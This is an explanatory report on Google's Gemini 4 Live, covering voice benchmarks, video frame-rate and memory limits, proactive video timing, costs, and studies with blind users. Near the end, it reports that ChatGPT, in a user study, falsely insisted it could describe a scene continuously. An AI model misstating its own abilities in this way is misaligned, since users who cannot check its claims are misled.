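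| Phonic 1 (High) | 88.9 | 79.9% | 98.9% | 93.8% | 1,014 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85.5 | 71.6% | 98.5% | 94.8% | 1,062 |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 84.7 | 75.0% | 98.3% | 90.8% | 949 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 83.3 | 74.5% | 90.1% | 88.3% | 984 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 82.5 | 59.3% | 89.0% | 90.2% | 1,001 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 79.1 | 68.6% | 97.7% | 86.0% | 927 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 76.0 | 30.1% | 91.7% | 94.6% | 1,063 |

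Phonic 1.1 beats Gemini 4 Live in every column and costs about the same, at $4.20 per hour of incoming speech. People prefer it even though it takes about twice as long to start speaking. Its results and Grok Voice 3.0's show that a model can be both good at tasks and pleasant to talk to.

Second-hand accounts of the launch put Gemini 4 Live fifth on τ-Voice 2.0. Working backwards from the overall index suggests that the two Phonic models scored about 85% to 87% and that GPT-Live-1 (Astra) scored about the same as Gemini 4 Live. Small differences near the top mean little, since one percentage point is one or two tasks out of 150. GPT-Live-1 also had some help because Artificial Analysis, following Sierra's defaults, gave extra instructions only to that model.

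Other models lead on individual tests. Ming-3.0-audio-flash has the best score on the spoken puzzles, at 99.8%. Gemini 4 Live is ninth, but the top nine are within 1.5 points of each other, so this test no longer separates the best models well. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with minimal thinking still has the highest preference rating, at 1,078.

Artificial Analysis also tests conversational timing with part of Full Duplex Bench ("full duplex" means listening and speaking at the same time). The test checks whether a model waits through a pause, takes its turn when the speaker has finished, deals with an interruption, and keeps talking when the listener murmurs "mm-hm". StepAudio 3 Realtime leads with 98.9%. Gemini 4 Live scores 94.5%, above Extended Thinking (91.9%) but slightly below Gemini 3.8 Live (96.1%).

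### What do these tests leave out?

Real callers hesitate and correct themselves more than a scripted customer does. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested tool use with recordings of hesitant human speech. Google's Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest system, at 4.25 seconds, but it took its turn in only 78% of cases, the lowest share of any system. Self-corrections, such as "a table for four, sorry, five", were among the most consistent causes of failure across all the systems. Callers may also change or withdraw a request while the booking system is still working on it, which *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests.

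An agent can also update the database correctly but give the caller false information, such as by booking the right table and inventing a cancellation policy. Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* raises this problem with tests that check only the final state. τ-Voice 2.0 checks what the model said in only some of its tasks. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) grades everything the agent said and did in 100 simulated financial-service calls. In some of those calls, the agent should refuse the request.

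τ-Voice 2.0 is also only in English, and its customers have just two voices. Version 1.0 had seven, four of them with strong accents. Ray and colleagues' March results suggest that this matters, since accents and noise together lowered the scores. Other languages bring other problems. Gosai, Gu and colleagues, in *Voice Showdown*, compared older models in more than 60 languages and found that some frequently replied in the wrong one.

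None of the main tests checks whether a model understands tone of voice. Liberman (2026), in *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, discusses a June study of four voice systems, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. The study's title, "Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen", suggests that the systems did poorly. All of these studies predate Gemini 4 Live, which may do better.

The largest omission from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard is vision. Every test uses only sound, so none measures how well a model interprets a camera image or a shared screen. Gemini 4 Live could score 79.6% on τ-Voice 2.0 and still misread the label on a medicine bottle. The tests also don't assess anything a model shows on screen while it speaks.

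## What can the model see, and what can it show?

In Gemini 4 Live, "visual" can refer to camera or screen input, or to the text and graphics that accompany a spoken answer in Search Live. A person can use either feature without the other. For example, they can point the camera at a sick plant and get a purely spoken answer, or ask about vacuum cleaners with the camera off and get a table of prices.

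Camera input is the older feature. By August 2025, users of the Gemini app could share their camera or screen, according to Google's *Gemini Live*. By March 2026, when Google expanded Search Live to more countries, Search Live accepted camera pictures and answered with speech and web links.

### How a picture reaches the model

The Chinese technology news site TMTPost (钛媒体) reported in *谷歌发布两款Gemini 4语音模型，实时翻译起播缩短至不到2秒* (2026) that Gemini 4 Live can watch a camera or shared screen once the user gives permission. A phone camera typically records about 30 images, or frames, a second, but in October 2026 Google told developers to send video to the model as individual images, at most one per second. The model therefore receives a series of still images with continuous sound.

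The images are also fairly small. In August 2026, Google recommended frames of 768 by 768 pixels. A typical phone screen is about 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high. If an app shrinks a shared screen to fit, the picture is only about 346 pixels wide, and letters that were 30 pixels high shrink to about 10. The model can probably still read a headline, but it may misread a footnote. With a camera, the user can get around this by moving closer, so that a medicine label, for example, fills the frame.

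The model then turns each frame into tokens. In July 2026, Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API* listed rates of 258 tokens per second for video and 25 for audio. At one frame per second, each frame takes up about as much of the model's memory as ten seconds of audio. Developers can lower the resolution so that each frame uses fewer tokens, which leaves room for a longer conversation but gives the model less detail.

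When the user asks "What's this?", the model has both the question and the recent frames, so it can see what the camera was pointing at. But the newest frame may be almost a second old. Gemini 4 Live can start speaking 0.39 seconds after a request, which is shorter than the gap between frames, so it may reply before a new frame arrives. If someone swings the camera from one cereal box to another while asking "And this one?", the latest frame may still show the first box.

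### What one frame per second misses

Suppose a train passenger points their phone out of the window. The app sends one frame at three seconds and another at four, but a station sign is in view only from 3.3 to 3.7 seconds, so neither frame contains it. If the passenger asks "What station was that?", the model can't read the name from the video, however good its image recognition is. It might still get the name from an announcement in the carriage, because it receives all of the sound.

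With random timing, a sign visible for 0.4 seconds has a 40% chance of appearing in a frame. The passenger can count on it appearing only if it stays in view for a full second, and even then the picture may be blurred.

Sampling also hides some kinds of movement. A customer might ask a support assistant whether the light on their router is steady or flashing. If the light flashes exactly once a second, it will be either on in every frame or off in every frame, so it will look steady. Google warned that the frame rate makes the Live API unsuitable for uses that involve fast-changing video, such as commentary on high-speed sports.

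An app can reduce the problem. The phone still records all 30 frames each second, so the app could send the sharpest one, or keep the last few seconds and send a missed frame when the user asks about it. This takes extra work from the developer, and it wouldn't help much with the router, where the answer depends on seeing many frames in order.

### How long the model remembers what it saw

In May 2026, Google's *Session management with Live API* listed a limit of two minutes for sessions with sound and video, and 15 minutes for sound alone, unless special settings were used. The limits were the same in October, when the documentation covered Gemini 3.8 Live.

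Google attributes the two-minute limit to the model's context window, the amount of material it can hold at once, which is 128,000 tokens. But sound and video together use 283 tokens per second, so the window would take about seven and a half minutes to fill, not two.

The limit may be left over from older models. In June 2025, Google listed a 32,000-token window for a Gemini 2.0 Live model, which would fill in just under two minutes. Or newer models may use more than 258 tokens per frame, since the sample code beside that figure is for a Gemini 2.5 model. But they would need about four times as many tokens per frame to fill the larger window in two minutes.

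Developers can remove the limit by turning on compression. When the conversation reaches a set length, the server drops the oldest parts or replaces them with a summary, but keeps the developer's instructions. By default, the server does this when the window is 80% full and cuts the conversation to half that size. At 283 tokens per second, the first cut comes after about six minutes and leaves about the last three minutes.

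So a session can run for an hour while the model retains only a few minutes of it. If someone walks around their flat with the camera on and asks ten minutes later where they left their keys, the frame showing the keys is probably gone. The model could still answer if somebody had mentioned the keys aloud and the summary included that remark.

Some apps will have a much shorter memory. Google's sample code starts compressing at 10,000 tokens and keeps 2,000. A video app with those settings will have a memory of 7 to 35 seconds.

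The connection also closes after about ten minutes. The server warns the app a minute beforehand, and the app can reconnect and continue the same conversation. The developer has to enable this, because it is off by default.

### Which limits apply to Gemini 4 Live?

Only the last row of this table comes from a description of Gemini 4 Live. The other rows come from Google's pre-launch developer documentation.

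| Limit | Figure | Date | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session with video, no compression | 2 minutes | May and October 2026 | Live API; Gemini 3.8 Live in October |
| Tokens per second | 258 for video, 25 for audio | July 2026 | Live API; sample code uses Gemini 2.5 |
| Recommended frame size | 768 × 768 pixels | August 2026 | Live API |
| Length of one connection | About 10 minutes | August 2026 | Live API |
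| Frame rate | 1 per second | October and November 2026 | Live API, including Gemini 3.8 Live |
| Context window | 128,000 tokens | 2 December 2026 | Gemini 4 Live |

The context window is the same size as before, according to TrustList's summary of the model card. The frame rate is probably unchanged too. Google Cloud still gave it as one frame per second in November, and neither McNeal nor TMTPost mentions an increase, which Google would likely have advertised alongside proactive video. Developers should check the current documentation before relying on this guess.

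These limits apply to developers who use the Live API. Google may give its own apps a higher frame rate or a longer memory.

### How well do models understand live video?

Answering questions about live video is harder than answering them about a finished recording, because the model has to answer from what it has seen so far. *OVO-Bench* (Niu, Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 644 videos and about 2,800 annotations that mark when things happen. Each question comes at a particular moment in a video. Some questions are about what is on screen then, some are about what happened earlier, and some require the model to wait until later in the video for the answer.

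People got 93% overall. The best of the models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got 63%, but the gap varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text on screen | 94% | 86% |
| Remembering an earlier event | 93% | 59% |
| Recognising that the video doesn't contain the answer | 91% | 53% |
| Counting repeated actions | 95% | 36% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to how well Gemini 4 Live would do. The differences between the tasks are a better guide. Newer models have probably improved at reading and remembering, but even a better model can't count movements that its frames don't capture. Someone skipping rope may jump twice a second, and at one frame per second at least half of those jumps will fall between frames.

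The third row applies to the train passenger if the station sign was never in a frame. The model should then reply that it didn't see the sign, because a confident wrong station name is worse than no answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised unanswerable questions like this only about half the time.

*OVO-Bench* is still easier than a real conversation in some ways, because its questions are typed and it doesn't penalize slow answers. *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?* (Pourreza, Dagli and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real use, with 2,900 videos in which people ask questions aloud about what is happening in front of the camera. The system has to work out when to answer as well as what to say, because a person may ask "What am I doing?" before they start doing it. Existing models did far worse than people. Training on similar videos closed much of the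 gap for many of the skills, which suggests that the models had seen too few conversations of this kind.

Both studies came out in early 2025, so neither tested Gemini 4 Live.

### What Search Live puts on the screen

In Search Live, the model's spoken answers now come with text and graphics that Google calls "glanceable visual responses" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Live Now Uses Gemini 4*). These depend on the question, and Google's examples are product comparisons, local results and step-by-step instructions. Users can keep talking while the visuals are on screen, or open links to websites.

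Suppose someone asks, "Which of these three cordless vacuums is best for a small flat?" The model might recommend the lightest one aloud and explain why, while the screen shows a table with the price, weight and battery life of each. Few people would remember all nine facts after hearing them, but they can find any of them in a table at a glance. If the user then asks, "What about the cheapest?", the model can answer aloud while the table stays in view.

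The new visuals also help people follow instructions. Google's example for camera input in March was a person installing a shelving unit. With the visuals, the same person could show Search the parts, hear what to do first, and see the numbered steps on screen while their hands are busy, so they wouldn't have to ask the model to repeat a step. This example uses both camera input and on-screen visuals, which may be why the two features are easy to confuse.

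Since August 2025, Gemini Live in the Gemini app has been able to highlight things on the camera view. If a user points the camera at two pairs of trainers, it can mark one of them on the screen. A highlight shows the user where to look in the existing picture, whereas Search Live creates something new. Google Cloud also offers developers "live avatars", animated characters whose movements match the speech, but this video adds no information to the answer.

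### Where do the visuals come from?

Google has not explained how Search Live makes its visuals. According to TrustList, Gemini 4 Live returns only audio and text, so it doesn't seem to draw pictures itself. It could write text that the Search app lays out as a table or a list of steps. Or Search could pass the question to a second model, which prepares the visuals while Gemini 4 Live talks.

Diaz (2026) reported in November, in *Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, that the Hydrogen model had already brought visual responses to Search. According to TrustList, Gemini 4 Live has some of Hydrogen's abilities, which would fit either explanation.

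If one model produces both the speech and the text, they will usually agree, but if two models work separately, the voice could recommend one vacuum cleaner while the table shows another as the better buy. Interruptions are also harder to handle with two models. When the user cuts in with "Only ones under £200", the server cancels the speech, but something also has to update the table. Google hasn't published tests of how often the speech and the screen match, or of how long the visuals take to appear, since the 0.39 seconds applies only to sound.

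Developers may not get these visuals with the model. McNeal mentions "real-time visual responses" in the same sentence as two features for developers, but describes the visuals only in Search Live. In October, the Live API's direct speech models could reply only with audio and an optional transcript.

A developer can build something similar with tool calls. A restaurant could give its assistant a "show dishes" tool, which displays a list of dishes in the restaurant's app. When a customer asks which dishes have no nuts, the model calls the tool with the right dishes and talks about them while the app shows their photos and prices. The restaurant has to design the display, but it controls what appears there. The photos and prices can come from its menu, so the model can't invent them.

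## How does proactive video decide when to speak?

With proactive video on, the model speaks when the picture from a camera or shared screen changes. Google has not described how the model decides when to speak, but published research on similar models shows several ways to make that decision.

Suppose our restaurant puts a tablet by its entrance to welcome guests while the staff are busy. With proactive video, the model can see a couple walk in and say "Good evening, do you have a booking?" An ordinary voice model would not speak until a guest spoke to it.

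### How does a developer switch it on?

凤凰网 reports that developers can manually turn on proactive video in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models. It is available as a preview in the Live API, so Google may still change how it works.

In the Live API, an app chooses its settings in the first message it sends after connecting. Google's October guide describes a `proactivity` field in that message, with an option called `proactive_audio`. That was the field's only option in May, according to *Gemini.Types.Live.ProactivityConfig*, part of the documentation for the independent programming library gemini_ex. Proactive video may well be another option in this field, but both documents predate the launch, so developers will need to check Google's current documentation for the exact name.

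The setting only allows the model to speak first. It doesn't tell the model what is worth mentioning, so the developer has to do that with written instructions. For the older audio setting, Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* explains that instructions can limit replies to certain topics, or to moments when someone prompts the model. If proactive video works the same way, the restaurant could write:

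> When a guest comes in from the street, welcome them once and ask whether they have a booking. Ignore waiters, guests who are leaving and people passing the window. If you are unsure, stay silent.

Without the word "once", the model could greet the couple again a second later, because they will still be in view. The instruction's second sentence covers changes that look like an arrival but aren't. A vaguer instruction, such as "Speak up if anything interesting happens", would leave the model to infer which events matter to the restaurant.

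### How is it different from proactive audio?

Proactive audio does nearly the opposite: it lets the model stay silent after someone has spoken.

For example, one guest at the entrance might ask another, "Shall we sit outside?" A voice model normally treats any speech it detects as a request, so it might answer. With proactive audio, it can detect that the question wasn't addressed to it. Google Cloud says this setting makes Gemini 2.5 Flash answer only queries "directed to the device".

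The restaurant would want both settings, one to greet guests and the other to stay out of their conversations. Gemini 4 Live may not offer both, because Google has not supported proactive audio in every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had it, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live did not, and Gemini 3.8 Live has it again.

Proactive video also needs a new kind of trigger. In an ordinary conversation, the model replies when the user stops speaking. If a couple walked in silently, the older models would receive the images but do nothing, because no speech would prompt a reply.

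Developers could partly get around this by having the app send a text message every few seconds, such as "Has a guest just come in? If not, say nothing." But the model might still answer "No, nobody has come in" aloud, and the developer would pay for every check.

### What has Google not disclosed?

To decide when to speak, the model needs some way to judge whether a change in the picture matters, as well as detect it. If someone is holding the phone in their hand, almost every pixel changes from one frame to the next, even when nothing of interest happens. On a shared spreadsheet, a single changed digit may be the one thing the user wants to hear about.

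Google has not said whether Gemini 4 Live makes this judgement for every frame or whether a smaller program first selects the frames worth checking. It has not said how confident the model must be before it speaks, or whether developers can adjust that threshold. It also has not published how often the model speaks without good reason or misses something it should have mentioned.

It is also unclear what happens when the model detects something while a person is talking. If a second couple arrives while the first is giving a name, the model could interrupt, wait, or never mention the new guests. With Gemini 3.8 Live, developers can choose among similar options for tool call results, but Google has not described an equivalent for things the model detects on video.

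### How do models learn when to speak?

A streaming model processes video as it arrives, and a proactive one must also choose when to speak. *SimplePro* (2026) describes three broad approaches: training the model itself to choose, adding a separate module, and refining the timing with reinforcement learning.

VideoLLM-online, an early streaming model, decides whether to speak after every frame. Language models already have a special token that marks the end of an answer, and VideoLLM-online also uses it to represent silence. According to *Proactive Assistant Dialogue Generation from Streaming Egocentric Videos* (2025), the system converts each frame into tokens, then the model predicts the next token. If it predicts the end token, it waits silently for the next frame. If it predicts anything else, it starts a reply.

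With this method, the same network decides whether to speak and what to say, so the decision can take the developer's instructions into account. The network also outputs only one token for each frame on which it stays silent.

Newer models have separate tokens for choices such as staying silent and responding. *BLIP-Live* (2026) trains a model to choose between silence, response and hold after each frame. The hold option can help the model distinguish moments when nothing is happening from moments when something is happening but it isn't time to speak. According to *Beyond Answering* (2026), another model, JoyAI-VL-Interaction, decides every second whether to stay silent, respond or delegate.

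The second approach uses a small, separate network as a trigger. It watches the video and calls a larger model when it detects something that may need a response. *IPIBench* (2026) gives the example of Dispider, which has different modules for perceiving, deciding and reacting. The small network takes little compute to run all day, but it may recognize less than the larger model. It might detect movement at the restaurant's door but not distinguish a guest from a waiter, so the larger model would also need to be able to stay silent.

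A remark can also come late even when the trigger fires on time. *Proact-VL* (2026) notes that triggered models tend to give long, slow answers, which don't suit live commentary, so its model generates short replies to short clips. The restaurant's tablet would need to be brief too, because guests won't listen to a long description of their arrival.

All of these models need examples of good timing, but most videos contain few moments when an assistant should speak. If it should speak at only one frame in 100, a model that never speaks is right 99% of the time. *Proactive Assistant Dialogue Generation from Streaming Egocentric Videos* identifies this imbalance as one of VideoLLM-online's two main weaknesses. Developers can counter it by showing the model fewer silent frames in training, or by penalising a missed remark more heavily than an unwanted one, but the model will talk too much if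 they overcorrect.

*BLIP-Live* trains on videos cut into pieces of 32 frames, which would be about half a minute each at one frame per second. With each piece, the model also receives the user's earlier requests and its own earlier responses. Without that record, it could greet the couple again after already greeting them.

Reinforcement learning, the third approach, lets a model try different moments to speak and rewards it for good ones. *IPIBench* says that MMDuet2 uses this method and treats silence as a possible action. An advantage is that the reward can reflect how late a remark is. A model that learns to copy the right choice for each frame may be marked just as wrong for greeting a guest one second late as for greeting an empty room.

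Most of this research assumes that the user has said what to watch for. *Beyond Answering* describes AURA 2.0, which instead looks for topics worth discussing and starts the conversation itself. That might suit a companion app, but the restaurant wouldn't want its tablet to start conversations about whatever it notices. *IPIBench* tests whether a model can keep watching while also answering ordinary questions and handling changes to its tasks. The tablet would need that ability if a guest asked where the toilets were just as another party arrived.

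Gemini 4 Live could use any of these methods. Deciding after every frame would fit the Live API, which already delivers one image at a time, but a separate trigger would be cheaper for Google to run.

### How do researchers test the timing?

A test of proactive video has to check when the model speaks as well as what it says. *OmniPro* (2026) does this with nine kinds of task, grouped into three levels of difficulty in understanding. Each example has a video, an instruction, marked moments when the model should respond, and the expected response at each.

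Many of those moments depend on sound. At the restaurant, a guest might ring a bell out of view of the camera, and a model that used only the video would miss it. Gemini 4 Live receives sound as well as images, but Google's description of proactive video mentions only changes in the picture, so the feature may not respond to the bell.

Suppose a test video contains five moments that call for a remark. A model speaks eight times, and four of its remarks come at the right moments. It has caught 80% of the events, but only 50% of its remarks were justified. A good test has to report both numbers, because a model that spoke every second would catch all five events but constantly interrupt the user. The test also needs a limit on how late a remark can be and still count.

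The overall scores on *OVO-Bench* don't measure timing alone, because they also include questions about the present and the past. Google has not published a result for Gemini 4 Live on *OVO-Bench* or *OmniPro*.

### How quickly could it react?

Even a model that always decides correctly can't react to a guest until a frame shows them. At one frame per second, a guest who appears at a random moment waits up to one second for the next frame, and half a second on average. The model then needs time to start speaking.

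| Step | Average time | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The guest appears in a frame | 0.50 s | The app sends one frame per second |
| The model starts to speak | 0.39 s | It is as fast as after a spoken request |
| **Total** | **0.89 s** | No network or playback delay |

A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 1.2 metres in that time. The distance could range from 0.5 to 1.9 metres, depending on when the next frame arrives. With the 0.2 seconds of network and playback delay from our booking example, the average rises to about 1.5 metres.

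That is fast enough to greet a guest, but it may be too slow to warn someone about a step. The warning also takes time to say. If it starts with "There's", the listener may walk another metre before hearing what the hazard is.

The second row of the table is the least certain. Artificial Analysis measured 0.39 seconds on spoken puzzles, where the model always had to reply and could start with an opener. With video, the model first has to judge whether to speak, which could take longer. But a greeting needs much less reasoning than a logic puzzle.

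Proactive video avoids one common delay. By default, the Live API waits for about 0.8 seconds of silence after a spoken request to make sure the person has finished, according to Google. That wait is unnecessary when nobody is speaking.

But some apps send frames less often than Google allows. In June 2026, LiveKit's *Gemini Live API plugin*, a guide for developers who connect to Gemini through LiveKit's software, listed a default of one frame per second while the user speaks and one every three seconds otherwise. This default suits an assistant that answers questions, because it needs the clearest view when someone asks one, but it is a poor choice for proactive video, which matters most when nobody is talking.

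At one frame every three seconds, the average wait for a frame is 1.5 seconds. The guest walks about 2.6 metres on average before the model starts to speak, and 4.7 metres in the worst case. A developer who uses this software can raise the frame rate, but has to know about the default.

### Why do fewer interruptions mean more missed events?

Even a low error rate adds up when a model makes thousands of decisions. At one decision per frame, the tablet makes 3,600 an hour. If it speaks on 0.5% of the frames that don't call for a remark, it makes 18 unwanted remarks an hour, or one every 200 seconds.

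Those mistakes could easily outnumber the useful remarks. If ten parties arrive in an hour and the tablet greets them all, only 10 of its 28 remarks will be justified. To the staff, it will seem wrong most of the time, even though it makes the right decision on 99.5% of frames.

The restaurant could make the model more cautious. Suppose the model scores each frame by how much it looks like a new arrival, and speaks when the score passes a threshold. Some waiters will score higher than some guests, for instance when the waiter wears a coat and the guest is half hidden by the door. With a higher threshold, the model will greet fewer waiters but also miss more guests.

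The next table shows how large this effect could be, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements of Gemini 4 Live. In this example, there are ten arrivals an hour, each visible in only one frame. The example's scores follow a bell curve, and the average arrival scores four standard deviations higher than the average ordinary frame.

| Ordinary frames that trigger a remark | Unwanted remarks per hour | Arrivals missed | Remarks that are justified |
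|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 | 5% | 21% |
| 0.5% | 18 | 8% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 18% | 69% |
| 0.01% | 0.36 | 39% | 94% |

In the last row, the tablet makes an unwanted remark only about once every three hours but ignores almost four in ten arrivals. A better model would separate guests from waiters more clearly and make fewer mistakes of both kinds. For any given model, though, the developer has to decide which mistake is worse. The restaurant can accept some missed greetings, because a waiter will notice the guests eventually. Someone who asks the model to watch a pan of hot oil would probably accept many false warnings to avoid missing a fire.

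Real events usually last longer than one frame, so the model has more than one chance to notice them. If a guest stays in view for three frames and the model's mistakes are independent, the share of missed arrivals in the last row falls from 39% to about 6%. But the mistakes won't be fully independent, because a guest who is hard to see in one frame will often be hard to see in the next.

The model could also wait until two frames in a row seem to show a guest before speaking. At the 0.5% setting, this would cut unwanted remarks from 18 an hour to about one every 11 hours if mistakes in different frames were independent. The share of missed arrivals would rise from 8% to 15% if each guest appeared in only two frames, and every greeting would come a second later. In practice, unwanted remarks would fall by less, because a waiter who looks like a guest in one frame will probably still look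 like one a second later.

Sending fewer frames reduces unwanted remarks too. At one frame every three seconds, the same 0.5% rate produces 6 an hour instead of 18. But a guest who crosses the camera's view in two seconds may never appear in a frame.

### How much does an hour of watching cost?

An hour of mostly silent watching would cost about $0.44 at Google's listed per-minute prices for the older Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Those prices are a reasonable guide to the new model's, since *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google kept the previous generation's prices, at roughly $0.023 per minute of active audio. That figure equals the older model's combined price for one minute of incoming audio and one minute of outgoing audio.

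| Item | Amount in one hour | Price per minute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming video | 60 minutes | $0.002 | $0.12 |
| Incoming audio | 60 minutes | $0.005 | $0.30 |
| Outgoing speech | 27 remarks of 3 seconds each | $0.018 | $0.02 |
| **Total** | | | **$0.44** |

Of the 27 remarks, nine are greetings and 18 are mistakes, as in the second row of the earlier table. A restaurant that ran the tablet for ten hours a day would pay about $130 a month.

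The microphone costs more than twice as much as the camera. The restaurant could save most of the money by sending only video until a guest arrives and then turning on the microphone, but until then the tablet would no longer pick up anyone calling from outside the camera's view.

The cost could be much higher. Google also lists a price of $1 per million tokens for incoming images and video, and at that price $0.002 a minute pays for only about 33 tokens a second. At the documented rate of 258 tokens a second, an hour of video costs $0.93 instead of $0.12, and the total rises to about $1.25. LiveKit says Gemini 3 models use more tokens per frame by default than Gemini 2.5 models.

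Google also charges for reasoning as output. If the model generated 50 tokens of reasoning about every frame, this would add $0.81 an hour at the older model's text price of $4.50 per million tokens. It is unknown whether Gemini 4 Live reasons about every frame. In Artificial Analysis' test of spoken conversation, Gemini 4 Live cost about five times as much per hour as Gemini 3.8 Live. If the prices are unchanged, the new model must be using many more tokens at its high thinking level.

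These estimates also assume that the developer pays for each frame only once. Some voice services charge for the whole conversation held in the model's context every time the model replies. If Google does this for proactive remarks, each one could cost about nine cents when the context holds four and a half minutes of sound and video. The 18 unwanted remarks would then add about $1.60 an hour, several times the basic cost of watching.

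An app could avoid much of the expense by using a simple motion detector on the tablet to send frames only when something moves near the door. If that happened for ten minutes in every hour, the restaurant would pay for one-sixth of the video. This works well with a fixed camera but not with a handheld one, because the whole picture moves all the time.

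## What does a watching assistant mean for blind users and for privacy?

Blind people could benefit more than most from proactive video, because they can't see when there is something to ask about. They also run more risk, because they can't check an answer by looking. Aira, an early user of the feature, is running a small test. The company connects blind and low-vision people with human interpreters, who describe what the customer's phone camera shows. Neither Aira nor Google appears to have published results.

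Proactive video also creates a privacy problem. A camera that waits for something to happen films everyone who passes in the meantime.

### What is Aira testing?

凤凰网 reports that Aira's prototype identifies objects as they come into view and speaks when new details appear. Someone looking for tomatoes in a cupboard could move the phone along the shelf and hear what each tin contains, without asking about every one. Aira is testing the prototype alongside its human service.

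The two companies have worked on such an assistant since at least May 2025, when they announced a pilot based on Project Astra, a research prototype from Google DeepMind. *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project* (Danielsen, 2025) summarises an interview in which Aira's chief executive, Troy Otillio, said the assistant could look out for bananas at a farmers' market and alert the user when they came into view. The idea of an assistant that speaks unprompted therefore predates December, when Google opened it to outside developers.

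Aira picked the 2025 testers from a waiting list. They had to be in the United States, but not in Illinois or Texas. They also signed a non-disclosure agreement, which limits what they can say publicly about how well the assistant works. It is unclear whether the same people and rules apply to the test Google mentioned in December.

A human interpreter silently joined each session in the pilot to judge the AI's performance and take over if it made something up. Aira's *Project Astra*, a page from May 2025, promised this supervision on every call. By February 2026, Aira said only that an interpreter was available to verify an answer or take over. The company may have stopped monitoring every call, or it may just have reworded the page.

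Aira also excluded outdoor navigation from the pilot, partly for safety. According to Double Tap's *AI with a Human Touch*, Aira designed the AI for short jobs such as reading post or checking the colour of clothes, and left complex navigation to people. In Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026), Otillio said AI still couldn't reliably help someone work out how many stairs were left in a staircase.

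Aira sells human help, so it has some interest in saying that people are still necessary. But it also struggles to find qualified interpreters, and AI costs it less, so it would have good reason to give AI more of the work if it thought the AI was ready.

### What does Guided Vision do?

Guided Vision is a feature of Gemini Live for blind and low-vision people. Google announced it on 1 September 2026, as reported in *Google's Guided Vision turns Gemini Live into a real-world visual guide* (McNeal, 2026), and began releasing it on Android phones a month later. In late November, Google said the feature had reached iOS.

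The user shares the phone's camera and hears a description of what is in front of it. They can then ask for details, such as the expiry date on a packet. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* that Gemini can tell them to pan right, tilt down or step back when the view isn't good enough. This helps because a blind person may not know that half the label is outside the picture.

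The cues work best if the user moves slowly. Suppose Guided Vision receives one frame per second, as the Live API does, and starts to say "stop" 0.89 seconds after the label comes into view, which is our earlier estimate of the delay for an unprompted remark. A user turning the phone at 30 degrees per second will have turned it about 27 degrees too far by then.

Guided Vision came out two months before Google released Gemini 4 Live, so it can't have started out on that model. It may have moved to the new model along with the rest of Gemini Live, but neither McNeal nor 凤凰网 mentions it in their reports on the December launch. Whether it uses proactive video is also unconfirmed.

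Google warns people not to use Guided Vision to navigate, move around safely or detect obstacles, and says it should not replace a cane, according to InternetUA's *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026).

### What happened when blind people tried live video?

The published studies with blind users tested older assistants. They show which problems Gemini 4 Live would have to solve, but not how well it works.

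In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025), six blind people and two with low vision tried ChatGPT's live video mode. The researchers prepared nine tasks, such as telling two spice bottles apart, finding an umbrella in a room and locating the stairs or a lift.

ChatGPT did well when the scene was still and the answer was in view. It correctly picked which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa. When glare hid a label, it told the participant to tilt the bar away from the light, and it then read the text.

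ChatGPT failed when people wanted it to keep watching. One man slowly turned a spice bottle and asked it to tell him when it could read the main label. It agreed, then said nothing while he turned the bottle all the way round. Another participant asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before finding it.

Proactive video should help with this problem, but not with the others in the study. ChatGPT described a staircase behind one woman, although the camera was pointing forwards and there was no staircase. All eight participants complained of unclear or inaccurate directions. ChatGPT also insisted that it could describe the scene continuously when it couldn't, which suggests that users shouldn't rely on asking a model whether it is still watching.

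*(Computer) Vision in Action* (Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues, 2026) compares how a blind woman looked for a stain on a blanket, first with an AI voice agent and then with an experienced sighted assistant on the phone. The human assistant started new actions in response to what the camera showed, and the agent did not. This makes a large difference in a search, because a person can say "Stop, back a bit" as soon as the stain comes into view.

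Two recordings of one participant can't show how often voice agents fail in this way, and Rudaz and colleagues don't claim otherwise. But the result matches the experience of every participant in Chang and colleagues' study.

The best error figures come from a study of photos, not live video. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks. They took photos, heard descriptions and asked 626 follow-up questions.

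The app's descriptions were accurate, averaging 2.9 out of 3. It did much worse at answering questions, getting 22.2% wrong and leaving another 10.8% unanswered, so about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. It had the most trouble with text and graphics, and some of its mistakes were hard to notice, such as giving a medicine dose as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

Participants nevertheless rated the app 3.76 out of 5 for trust. They used it to identify medicines, confirm doses and check whether food was safe. Good descriptions may have led them to trust the answers too much, and a fluent voice could have the same effect.

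Some answers are accurate but unhelpful. Mirchandani (2026), in *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles*, reports on a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI, an app that describes photos, often gave blind users long answers instead of the detail they needed. In Chang and colleagues' study, ChatGPT sometimes asked participants to check things by eye, even after they had explained that they were blind. *Sighted by Default* (2025), based on interviews with 15 blind and low-vision people about problems with AI assistants, takes its title from the assumption that users can see.

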